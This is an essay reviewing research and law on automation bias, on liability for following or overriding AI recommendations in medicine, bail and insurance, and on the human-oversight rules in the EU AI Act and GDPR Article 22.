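- Bushway, Owens and Piehl studied cases in which someone had miscalculated the sentence recommended by official guidelines. The mistakes affected the sentences that judges imposed, in both directions. No AI was involved, but this is a rare example from real courts of people following recommendations that were demonstrably wrong.
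- Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges made harsher bail decisions after the arrest of an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. That would make sense if the news made judges more afraid of criticism, though it may also have made them think that defendants were more dangerous.

Fear of criticism can also make officials wary of an algorithm. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) points out that using a score that misrepresents a defendant's risk can damage a judge's legitimacy. A judge who expects the public to distrust the software may feel safer ignoring it.

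### Being accountable for accuracy, compliance or results

For decades, psychologists have studied a milder form of blame by telling people they will have to justify what they did. The effect depends a good deal on what people have to justify.

Much of the early work used flight simulations, and it shows how people behave when nobody threatens them with blame. Skitka's *Automation* describes an experiment with 80 students, half of whom had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always right. The aid made six recommendations that the other instruments contradicted, and on average the students followed almost four of them. Nearly a quarter followed all six. Yet the students underestimated the aid, guessing that its instructions were right 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

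In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer events that the automated aid had not announced and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. A later experiment on simulated combat, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had a similar result. In it, 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, but only among students who were not accountable for their work.

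The evidence on professionals is less clear. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in simulated flights and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. This may be because the pilots already felt strongly responsible. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and made fewer errors. But careful people may be more likely to feel accountable, in which case making a careless pilot feel accountable would not necessarily help.

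These experiments come closer than the Kentucky study to measuring checking, but they tested a different kind of blame. Students held accountable for accuracy had to answer for an error whether it came from following the aid or overriding it, and they had no reason to think a mistaken override would count against them more. In the earlier calculation, this amounts to raising the shares *a* and *b* together, which encourages checking.

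By contrast, people held accountable for complying with an AI only have to agree with it. An employee whose manager asks only about overrides can avoid questions by never overriding the AI. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, note that accountability often leads to more effort and better decisions, but that anticipating what a third party wants can make decisions worse. A manager who expects investors to respect an algorithm's estimate has a reason to adopt it even when the manager's own estimate is better.

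When people are accountable for results, they may become both more careful and more biased. *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compares tennis umpires' calls before and after tournaments introduced Hawk-Eye, a camera system that can publicly overrule them. Umpires made fewer mistakes overall, but they also became more inclined to call balls in. Wrongly calling a ball out stops a point that should have continued, which is probably the more embarrassing mistake when it is exposed. Unlike a radiologist who sees an AI flag before deciding, the umpires couldn't protect themselves by agreeing with the system, because Hawk-Eye reviewed their calls only afterwards.

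Malpractice law combines these kinds of accountability awkwardly. Courts consider whether the doctor took reasonable care, which sounds like accountability for the quality of the decision, but they do so only after a patient has come to harm. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, concluded from earlier research that accountability encourages self-critical thinking mainly when people know in advance that they will answer to an audience whose views they can't guess, and which cares about accuracy and about how they reached the decision. But a radiologist who dismisses an AI flag can easily guess what the patient's lawyer will ask.

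It is also uncertain how well the older results apply to modern AI. In a thesis on accountability and automation, Wilkins finds surprisingly little research on the subject and doubts that earlier results necessarily carry over. The students in Skitka's study could check the aid against gauges that were never wrong. Radiologists have no such gauge, so feeling more accountable might make them look harder without making them better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

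### How malpractice law changes medical practice

Most evidence that legal liability changes what doctors do comes from medicine without AI. American states have traditionally compared a doctor accused of negligence either with doctors in the same area or with doctors nationally. Frakes (2013), in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, studied what happened when states moved from the local comparison to the national one. Their use of various treatments and tests moved toward the national rate, closing 30–50% of the gap. Patients' health did not change measurably.

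This is strong evidence that doctors respond to the specific conduct the law expects, as well as to the general threat of a lawsuit. It suggests that if courts treated following an AI's suggestion as normal practice, doctors would follow those suggestions more often. But the rules Frakes studied applied to every case a doctor saw, and experts could testify about what those rules required. No court has yet announced a comparable rule about AI, so doctors have to guess what the law expects when they use it.

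The threat of lawsuits also leads to defensive medicine, which is care that protects the doctor more than it helps the patient. Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2005), in *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment*, surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties that attract many lawsuits, and 93% said they practised defensively, for example by ordering unnecessary tests. Although nearly all of them reported doing this, the effect on total care seems fairly small. Active-duty members of the US armed forces cannot sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals, while their families can. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, used this difference to estimate that immunity from lawsuits reduces hospital spending on inpatients by about 5%, without measurable harm to patients.

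Defensive medicine makes doctors more likely to follow an AI that raises an alarm, because the usual response to an alarm is another test. If the AI finds nothing, fear of a lawsuit could still lead a doctor to override it and order the test. A deviation penalty instead pushes doctors towards the AI's answer, even when that answer is to do nothing. In the chest X-ray experiment, keeping the results on file appeared to increase agreement with false all-clears as well as with false alarms, which looks more like a deviation penalty than defensive medicine. The evidence for the all-clears is weak, though, because that difference is about one decision in 20.

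### What clinicians say about rejecting a flag

Some doctors worry about disagreeing with an AI. Stroud, Curtis and colleagues (2025), in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 21 psychiatrists and 21 family doctors in early 2022 about hypothetical tools, including one that flags patients at risk of suicide. One family doctor imagined talking to a flagged patient, seeing no immediate danger, and then learning that the patient had died by suicide. The doctor wondered whether the flag would create liability. A school therapist quoted by Albright was also uneasy about letting someone go home after a system had rated them high risk.

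A suicide flag is harder to dismiss safely than a flag on a scan, because a radiologist can look at the images again, while a family doctor has only a conversation with the patient and an uncertain prediction. Another doctor in the study complained that a warning is no use without a treatment to offer, such as a counsellor with free appointments. A doctor with no treatment to offer could take the flag seriously and still have a warning on record without an adequate response.

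The interviews don't suggest that doctors feel safe when they follow the AI. One psychiatrist said it would still be the psychiatrist's fault if they trusted the machine and the patient died. This fits the evidence that people tend to blame doctors whichever mistake they make. Some of the doctors Stroud and colleagues interviewed may therefore fear liability in general more than the extra liability for overriding. All the doctors interviewed worked for one health system and were discussing imaginary cases, so the study can't show how common these worries are or whether they change anyone's decisions.

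Outside medicine, people may accept a system's decisions because they have little power at work. Adensamer and colleagues cite research in which employees with little say over a system accepted its decisions without question, and other research in which staff avoided the system as much as they could.

### The experiment nobody has run

No study appears to have varied the liability rule and measured how many AI errors users catch. Researchers could tell some radiologists that they face greater liability for wrongly overriding the AI than for wrongly agreeing with it, and tell others that the liability is the same. Both groups would then read the same scans with the same AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Bernstein's group has studied the two parts separately, by asking mock jurors to judge a radiologist's liability and by having radiologists read scans knowing whether the AI's results would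 stay on file.

The researchers would also need to record how people reached their decisions. Jovchevski and colleagues note that experimenters typically identify automation bias by observing whether people verified the AI's output. For scans, the researchers could track which images radiologists opened and where they looked. These records would matter because a penalty that stops radiologists from looking needs a different remedy from one that leads them to see the error and sign anyway.

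The experiment's design could also distort the answer. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, criticise a Wisconsin trial in which a single judge saw risk scores only for even-numbered cases. They argue that people like to be consistent, so a judge who sees a score half the time may ignore it altogether. A radiologist whose liability changed from scan to scan might likewise check every scan the same way, so it would be better to assign each radiologist one liability rule for the whole experiment. Raji and Liu also expect people to follow an AI less as they see it make more mistakes, so an experiment with many planted errors would underestimate how often people follow a tool that is rarely wrong.

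A hospital could test the effect of blame by changing how it reviews errors for half its radiologists, which it can't do with malpractice law. It might promise them that it will examine every serious error equally closely, whether or not the radiologist agreed with the AI, and keep its usual practice for the rest. It could then count how many of the AI's mistakes each group reported.

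## Do duties to oversee AI, or to justify overriding it, produce a real check?

Many laws already require a person to oversee an AI or make the final decision, and some organisations require anyone who overrides an AI to explain why. The European Union's AI Act contains detailed oversight duties, but most do not apply yet.

### What the AI Act asks of developers and deployers

The oversight duties cover high-risk systems. These include AI used in hiring, credit and law enforcement, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text, the developer (which the Act calls the "provider") must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people assigned to do so must be able to:

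- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation;
- stop the system safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer, such as a hospital or agency, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if there is reason to think it presents a risk.

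Neither article requires anyone to examine a case before agreeing with the AI. A hospital could buy a tool with a clear override button, train its radiologists to use it, and then allow them 30 seconds per scan. Article 26 sets no minimum time and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A lawyer could argue that 30 seconds is not the "necessary support", or that a radiologist who gets into trouble for overriding the AI lacks the necessary "authority". The second argument would make Article 26 a rule against penalising overrides, but the text does not say this explicitly.

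The Act is much stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, whereas rejecting a match requires no second person. This is the closest the Act comes to requiring a real check, although both people could still approve a match without examining it. EU or national law can waive the requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum authorities, whose use of a false match can do serious harm.

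None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Its preamble blames late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the new dates are:

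- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which, as the National Law Review notes, include employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement;
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, including medical devices.

A tool that flags brain bleeds would normally belong to the later group. The amendments did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but they softened a separate duty on staff training, so organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI instead of ensuring that it is sufficient.

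### A duty to know about automation bias

Article 14 of the AI Act makes the developer responsible for keeping people aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU rule that names a cognitive bias. They find that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the right ones. It falls on the developer because the Act follows product safety law, which regulates whoever makes the product. But psychological research traces the bias to fatigue, workload, training, accountability and the social environment as well as to the design of the screen. For example, the developer of a head-scan tool can put a warning next to its flag but can't give the radiologist more time to look at the scan.

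Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty to guard against automation bias. They reason that the legislature thought the bias important enough to name in the rules on oversight, so the "competence, training and authority" that Article 26 requires should include some protection against it. They call this reading plausible, which seems fair, but a deployer can answer that Article 26 does not mention the bias.

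Laux and Ruschemeier also worry that developers will treat the duty as met once they add a paragraph to the manual. Such a notice probably wouldn't do much. The students in Skitka's flight simulation knew that their automated aid could be wrong and still often followed its false recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore want the Act read as requiring measures that reduce the bias in practice. They suggest that technical standards should refer to current research, and that testing each oversight arrangement experimentally could be the ideal, though they expect regulators to be reluctant to accept the expense.

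Even an effective warning would not help a radiologist who already knows that most flags are false but follows them for fear of a lawsuit. Fear of blame may be the smaller problem, though, since keeping the results on file explained only a minor part of the extra errors in the chest X-ray experiment. If that holds elsewhere, curing automation bias would prevent more errors than removing the fear of blame. But the Act requires awareness of the bias, which may not cure it or remove the fear.

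The duty would also be hard to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, so a regulator would probably have to infer its absence from biased decisions. A single decision rarely shows bias, because a person who agreed with a wrong suggestion may have studied the case and made an honest mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier expect such disputes to depend on expert witnesses, who could review the working conditions and the time stamps on decisions. Time stamps can prove only the worst cases, such as when someone spent two seconds on each scan.

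Sometimes people don't agree on what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of hiring software whose developer promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. The software selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. If a manager approves this list, the approval doesn't show whether the manager deferred to the software without thinking or decided that the list was fair. The manager could have thought it fair because one more woman would have made the rates equal and EU discrimination law does not use a fixed 80% rule.

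A developer that takes the duty seriously could overdo it. In the published version of their article, Laux and Ruschemeier note that developers have an incentive to make users too sceptical, for example by attaching doubts to every output. The developer would look compliant, while the deployer and the people affected would bear the consequences of mistaken overrides. The Act does not mention the opposite bias, an unreasonable reluctance to rely on algorithms, which they read as a possible choice to tolerate human errors more readily than a transfer of power to machines. Some added doubt might improve the decisions of a radiologist under heavy pressure to agree with the AI, but adding it for everyone would also make the decisions of already cautious users worse.

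The Act also lets a developer exempt certain systems from the high-risk rules by judging, before sale, that they pose no significant risk. One ground is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". A system can therefore escape the rules meant to make human checks effective because a human is expected to check it. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may over-rely on these supporting systems, and that the Act does not define what the reviewer must do.

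### When a human decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the exception is contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

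The word "solely" seems to let a business avoid the rule by having an employee sign the computer's answer. The EU Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023 with *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the court called OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked what information SCHUFA held on her and how it had reached her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

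The EU court looked at how banks used the score. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The EU court held that where a lender "draws strongly" on such a score, calculating it is itself an automated decision with a significant effect, which Article 22 prohibits unless one of the exceptions applies. The judges reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap, because only the bank would count as the decision-maker, and it generally couldn't explain the score, as SCHUFA could.

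The judgment matters for advisory AI because the arrangement counted as automated decision-making even though the bank had the formal power to approve. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a deployer could satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act, with a trained overseer who is fully aware of automation bias, and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. Because the responsibility falls on organisations, it gives them a reason to make human review genuine without threatening the reviewer.

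How far this extends is less certain. The case involved three parties, and the court relied on the risk that the applicant would be unable to get an explanation from any of them. When a hospital runs a tool itself, no outside company calculates a score and disclaims the decision, so part of that reasoning doesn't apply. The court also set no threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score, and it didn't specify how much a human reviewer would have to do for a decision to stop being automated. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a person really made a particular decision.

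How often people agree with the AI is a poor test of human involvement, because even a careful user of an accurate tool rarely has reason to disagree. The easiest way to pass would be to override some suggestions for show. The court did not adopt this test, but its reliance on what banks do in "almost all cases" could encourage its use.

Article 22 may change. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights group EDRi, reports that an early draft from the member states dropped a European Commission proposal to weaken it. The member states have since agreed their negotiating position on the GDPR, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, but talks with the European Parliament can't start until Parliament has agreed its own position.

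### Staff who must stay close to the algorithm

These laws try to prevent people from agreeing with AI too easily, but an employer can press them hard to agree. The most striking allegations concern UnitedHealth, a large American health insurer, and an algorithm called nH Predict. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built the tool, which compares a patient with about six million others in a database and predicts how many days of rehabilitation the patient should need.

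HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* describes the resulting lawsuit, which the estate of Gene Lokken and others filed in Minnesota federal court in November 2023. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. According to the article, naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted days, and staff who missed it risked discipline whatever the patient's doctor advised.

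A 1% margin leaves almost no room for judgment. If it applied to each patient, a prediction of 20 days would allow a difference of less than five hours. If it applied to the average across an employee's patients, the employee could give one patient an extra week only by taking a week from others. In either case, the employee would be penalized for departing from the prediction even when the departure was right, which is harsher than penalizing only mistaken departures. A court, at least in principle, considers whether someone was careless, while this kind of target measures only how far the employee departed from the algorithm's prediction.

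Under such a target, a low override rate would not be evidence that the tool was accurate. The lawsuit instead cites appeals, alleging that about 90% of the denials that patients appealed were overturned and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. These figures do not support the popular claim that the algorithm has a "90% error rate", because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800 denials on appeal, so the company could not cite them as correct.

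UnitedHealth, Humana and Cigna are all defending lawsuits over algorithmic denials. The claim against Humana concerns the same tool. The complaint against Cigna concerns a different system and alleges that doctors denied claims in batches, at about one a second. If that is true, a qualified doctor with full authority signed every denial, which would have satisfied a rule that merely required a doctor's decision. The staff at naviHealth may have had a different problem, since they could have examined a patient's case thoroughly and still had no safe way to act on what they found.

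### The case for asking why someone overrode the AI

Most rules that make overriding the AI harder are milder than a 1% target. An organisation might require a supervisor's approval, alert a manager, or ask for a reason. The Federation of State Medical Boards and Kentucky's bail law both call for a reason.

There are good arguments for such rules. A written reason helps the user in court, and having to write one may prevent overrides based on a hunch or a prejudice. Laux and Ruschemeier cite proposals in the United States to record judges' decisions to expose racial or gender bias, which shows up only across many cases. Developers can also use the reasons to learn where the tool fails. If twenty radiologists reject flags on scans from the same machine and mention the same blurred patch, somebody can fix the problem.

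A supervisor's approval can also prevent errors. In the earlier invented example, the AI makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and a user who checks those cases makes 80 good overrides and 45 bad ones, which leaves 65 errors. If a supervisor then reviews every override and judges 80% of them correctly, the supervisor blocks 36 of the 45 bad overrides but also 16 of the 80 good ones, which leaves 45 errors.

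The approval rule reduces errors only if more than about 64% of users keep checking. If having to explain overrides to a supervisor leads all of them to follow the AI unchecked, there are no overrides to review and all 100 of the AI's errors go through. The supervisor may see very few bad overrides and believe the rule is working.

Requiring written reasons for overrides has the same weakness on a smaller scale. In the example, a user who bears the full harm of both kinds of mistake would keep checking until writing a reason took six times as much effort as the check. But many users bear less than the full harm. For a user who bears 60% of it, checking is barely worthwhile, and they would stop if the note took half as much effort as the check. As with heavier penalties, this user would stop looking for errors before they stopped correcting the ones they happened to notice.

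### Asking for reasons both ways, or on a random sample

An obvious remedy is to ask users for reasons whether they accept or override the AI's suggestion. The table continues the example of the user who bears 60% of the harm from either mistake. Checking takes 2 units of effort and writing a note takes 1.

| When the user must write a reason | Average cost of following unchecked | Average cost of checking and acting on it | What the user does |
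|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.0 | 5.9 | Checks |
| After every override | 6.0 | 6.025 | Follows unchecked |
| After every decision | 7.0 | 6.9 | Checks |
| After one decision in eight, chosen at random | 6.125 | 6.025 | Checks |

Requiring a note on every case removes the distortion because the note no longer depends on the answer. But the notes use up 1 unit per case of the 1.5 that checking is worth to everybody together, after deducting the effort of checking. Requiring notes on a random one in eight cases uses up only an eighth of a unit per case, and produces as many notes as a user who checks would write if they had to explain every override.

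Both versions preserve the user's existing reasons to check but add no new ones. They also assume that justifying agreement takes as much effort as justifying disagreement, which is unlikely if "I agree with the AI" is an acceptable answer, because a radiologist can paste that sentence into every report. To make the two equally demanding, the form would have to require radiologists to state what in the images supports the conclusion, apart from the AI's opinion, and someone would have to read the answers.

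The sample works better if users don't know which cases it will include until they have signed, because they then have to be ready to explain any of them. An organisation could also penalise users who turn out not to have looked at the case, if it can find out. How well this works depends on how the organisation treats honest mistakes.

Suppose the user bears half the harm after wrongly following the AI but all of it after wrongly overriding it, and the organisation samples 5% of cases. Following the AI unchecked costs the user 5 per case, looking at the case but following the AI regardless costs 7, and checking and acting on the result costs 7.5. Because looking adds 2 to the cost of following and only 5% of cases are sampled, a sanction for not looking would have to exceed 40 units to make the user look. Even then, the user would look at every scan and still follow the AI, because that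 is cheaper than acting on what the scan shows. To change this, the sanction would also have to cover agreeing with the AI against the evidence.

If the user instead bore half the harm either way, their expected loss would be 5 from following the AI unchecked and 5.25 from a real check. A sanction of just over 5 units, a twentieth of the harm from a wrong decision, would then be enough to make the user check and act on the result. Auditing agreements is a poor substitute for removing the deviation penalty, but once that penalty is gone, adding audits could work with only a small sanction.

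When the tool is accurate, the auditor would also need to judge the reasoning instead of waiting for mistakes to turn up. If a radiologist had blindly followed the best Stockholm tool, a random sample of 50 reports would have had only about an even chance of containing any errors.

### Moving the responsibility to the front line

The sampling scheme assumes that the organisation wants to know whether its staff are checking. Green (2022) gives reasons to doubt this in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He collected 41 policy documents from around the world, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. He describes rules in Canada, which requires a human to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI, and in Washington State, which allows some government uses of facial recognition only if important decisions receive "meaningful human review".

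Green objects that these policies assume people can catch an algorithm's errors, while most of the research suggests they can't do so reliably. An agency can then adopt a bad algorithm because a person is nominally in charge, and when the algorithm does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. Yet the caseworker or judge being blamed did not choose the algorithm and may be unable to see how it works. The title of Wagner's 2019 paper on human agency in automated decisions, *Liable, but Not in Control?*, describes this position.

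This complaint differs from the one about deviation penalties. Making front-line users responsible for both kinds of mistake could in theory encourage checking, but only if a check is feasible and reasonably accurate. The deployer decides how much time and training users get, and has less reason to pay for either if it can shift the blame to them. Users may then be the least able to check AI suggestions even though they have the strongest motive to do so.

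However, Green's conclusion about human ability is too general. In McLaughlin and Spiess's hiring game, people made better decisions with well-designed advice than alone. The game was online and players faced no blame, so conditions were very different from those in a welfare office. Still, the result suggests that the quality of oversight depends on how an organisation sets it up, which supports Green's remedy more than his pessimism.

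Green's proposed remedy is to make an agency justify both the algorithm and the planned human oversight before using them. The agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and give evidence that people can oversee it as planned and that it improves their decisions. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not proceed without approval. Green adds that putting a human in charge of an algorithm should not make it acceptable if it violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy.

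If caseworkers in a trial know that nobody will discipline them for disagreeing with the algorithm, they may override it freely and catch many of its errors. They might behave quite differently once each override needed a written reason and a manager's approval. The trial would therefore give the agency useful evidence only if it used the forms, deadlines and disciplinary rules that the agency meant to keep.

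## When is it right to penalise people for overriding an AI?

Penalising overrides can protect people if most overrides are mistakes. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and its users override it 100 times, 25 times correctly and 75 times wrongly. The overrides remove 25 errors and add 75, which raises the total from 50 to 100. A penalty heavy enough to stop every override would bring the total back to 50, so 50 fewer patients or defendants would get the wrong decision.

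If wrongly overriding an AI is as harmful as wrongly accepting its suggestion, overrides do more good than harm only when more than half of them are right. They must be right more often if a wrong override is the worse mistake. Suppose again that a missed brain bleed is as bad as 1,000 unnecessary repeat scans, and that accepting an AI's flag means only repeating the scan. A radiologist who rejects flags would then have to be right more than 99.9% of the time to do more good than harm.

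### Evidence that people override too much

The strongest evidence for a penalty comes from bail decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang measured how well judges did when they overrode an algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of them did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. A general penalty would therefore improve most judges' decisions but also discourage the few judges whose overrides were better than the algorithm's recommendations.

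Doctors can also make poor use of good predictions. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave 227 professional radiologists chest X-rays from past patients. Some X-rays came with an AI's estimate of the probability of disease, the patient's clinical history, or both, and others came with neither. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with five experienced chest radiologists. The AI, a model from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the participants, but seeing its predictions did not make them more accurate on average. They moved towards the AI's estimates, but gave them too little weight compared with their own judgment.

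This is a common result. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, a person working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, though usually better than the person alone. The pairs did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, but did better than either alone when the person was better than the AI. The chest X-ray results fit this pattern, since most of the radiologists were less accurate than the AI and gained nothing on average from its help.

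In principle, a penalty for overriding an AI can correct for people giving it too little weight. Suppose a doctor puts the odds that a patient has a disease at 1 to 6, or about 14%, and an AI then flags the patient. The flag should multiply the odds by nine, raising the chance to 60%, but a doctor who trusts it too little might only triple them and arrive at 33%. If missing the disease and treating a healthy patient are equally harmful, the doctor should treat when the chance is above 50%, so this doctor wrongly withholds treatment. If a penalty made missing the disease after a flag three times as bad for the doctor as treating needlessly, the doctor's threshold would fall to 25% and the patient would be treated.

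The same penalty does harm if the doctor was right to discount the flag. The AI may have reacted to a shadow that the doctor had already examined and judged harmless. The flag then adds less information, so tripling the odds may be correct. The penalty would push the doctor to treat a patient who is probably healthy.

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists also neglected this overlap, treating the AI's estimate and their own as independent evidence although both came largely from the same X-ray. The researchers prove that if people's only mistake were giving the AI too little weight, its predictions would still help them. But in the experiment, the predictions made radiologists less accurate when the AI was uncertain. A penalty for departing from the AI would push them further towards its advice in those cases. The researchers calculate that most cases would be better handled by a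 radiologist alone or the AI alone than by a radiologist assisted by the AI.

### When the user knows something the AI does not

Clinical history made the radiologists more accurate. It included the treating doctor's reason for ordering the X-ray and the patient's vital signs and lab results. The AI had none of this information. A radiologist who overrides the AI because of a lab result is using evidence that the AI's accuracy figures don't reflect.

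A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a rare test of whether people use such information well. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied hotline workers who decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. A tool gave each report a risk score from 1 to 20. If it predicted a high enough risk that a child would end up in care, the worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. The fault fed incorrect data into the tool, so some scores were wrong, but workers could still look up the correct records.

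Workers investigated 66% of all reports the tool marked for mandatory investigation, but only 57% of those it marked because of the fault. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigations into the underrated reports led the agency to offer services, compared with 15% of investigations into the rest.

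These workers' judgment helped, even though overriding the tool's strongest warnings took extra effort. But they still followed most of the mistaken warnings, and the study can't show whether they would have rejected more without the approval rule. The study also counted a score as "wrong" if it differed from what the tool should have displayed, whether or not it was wrong about the child.

### Do radiologists and AI miss different bleeds?

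If people and AI make different mistakes, a penalty that stops people overriding the AI also stops them correcting its mistakes. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* (Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues, 2025), a study from Moscow, examined 3,409 head scans from 67 medical organisations. Three commercial AI tools together missed 45 of 1,101 brain bleeds, and radiologists found all 45. The radiologists missed 12 others, which the AI had flagged.

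| Disagreement | Radiologist right | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged a bleed, radiologist reported none | 293 | 12 |
| AI found nothing, radiologist reported a bleed | 45 | 4 |

Radiologists were right in 338 of the 354 disagreements, or 95%. They also corrected all of the AI's errors, which is hard to believe, and the study's design may explain part of it. The two experts who decided whether each scan showed a bleed could see both the radiologist's report and the AI's result. If the experts tended to trust their colleagues, the radiologists would look more accurate than they were. The experts may also have overlooked faint bleeds that both the radiologist and the AI had missed, and recorded those scans as clear. That would make it seem that the two never missed the same bleed.

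At other hospitals, human and AI misses overlap more. In Geneva, the tool flagged only 6 of the 12 bleeds that residents missed. In Stockholm, the best tool flagged 17 of the 24 that the first reader missed, but Järlevi and colleagues report that the other two tools each flagged only 3. People and AI do make different mistakes, but an AI may catch anything from an eighth of the human misses to all of them.

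The 12 missed bleeds in Moscow are also weaker evidence for combining people with AI than they appear, because the radiologists already had access to the AI's results when they missed them. They may have rejected the AI's flags or, since using it was optional, never opened its results.

A penalty for overriding would be meant to protect patients whose bleeds the AI flagged but the radiologist dismissed. If radiologists had repeated the scan for all 305 rejected flags, they would have ordered about 24 needless scans for every extra bleed found. That would be worthwhile if a missed bleed is as bad as 1,000 needless scans, although most of these bleeds were small and may have mattered less. Looking at the images again would cost less than repeating the scan, and might have been enough to find many of the bleeds. So the figures support blaming a radiologist who dismisses a flag without a second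 look, but not one who looks again and still disagrees.

### Could liability push the human out?

A penalty that makes sense today could still have bad effects over time. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, argue that malpractice law could first require doctors to use AI and then leave them with little to do. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An AI becomes clearly better than doctors at some kind of diagnosis, and courts start to treat failing to use it as negligent.
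2. Overriding the AI becomes a serious legal risk, because the doctor is departing from the more accurate opinion.
3. Hospitals save money by employing fewer specialists, who each review more cases and have less time to notice subtle errors.
4. Fewer doctors train in the specialty, and their skills decline.
5. Developers then lack the experts they need to label new training data, for example when a new scanner produces sharper images that the old AI can't read reliably.

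The problem would be worse if the AI also chose treatments. If it always recommended the same treatment for a set of symptoms, hospitals would stop collecting evidence on whether another worked better. Correct overrides would supply some of that evidence, but a heavy penalty for overriding would make them rare.

The legal part of this argument has precedents. American courts soon expected doctors to X-ray suspected fractures, and automated defibrillators became standard equipment for first responders about ten years after the first articles on their clinical use. The law can also favour a technology for too long. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of babies' heartbeats during labour would halve deaths and brain damage. Later studies undercut this, but patients kept winning malpractice cases. A penalty for overriding an AI could likewise outlast the evidence that justified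 it.

Whether AI is already better than doctors depends on the task. In Geneva, the tool found 84% of bleeds and the residents found 96%. In Stockholm, the best tool found slightly more than the first reader but fewer than the specialist who read the scans second. But Berz cites a Microsoft system that correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of case studies, more than four times the rate of experienced doctors. The Geneva hospital tested version 1.0 of its tool, and AI has improved quickly since, so the head-scan results are no reason to dismiss the argument.

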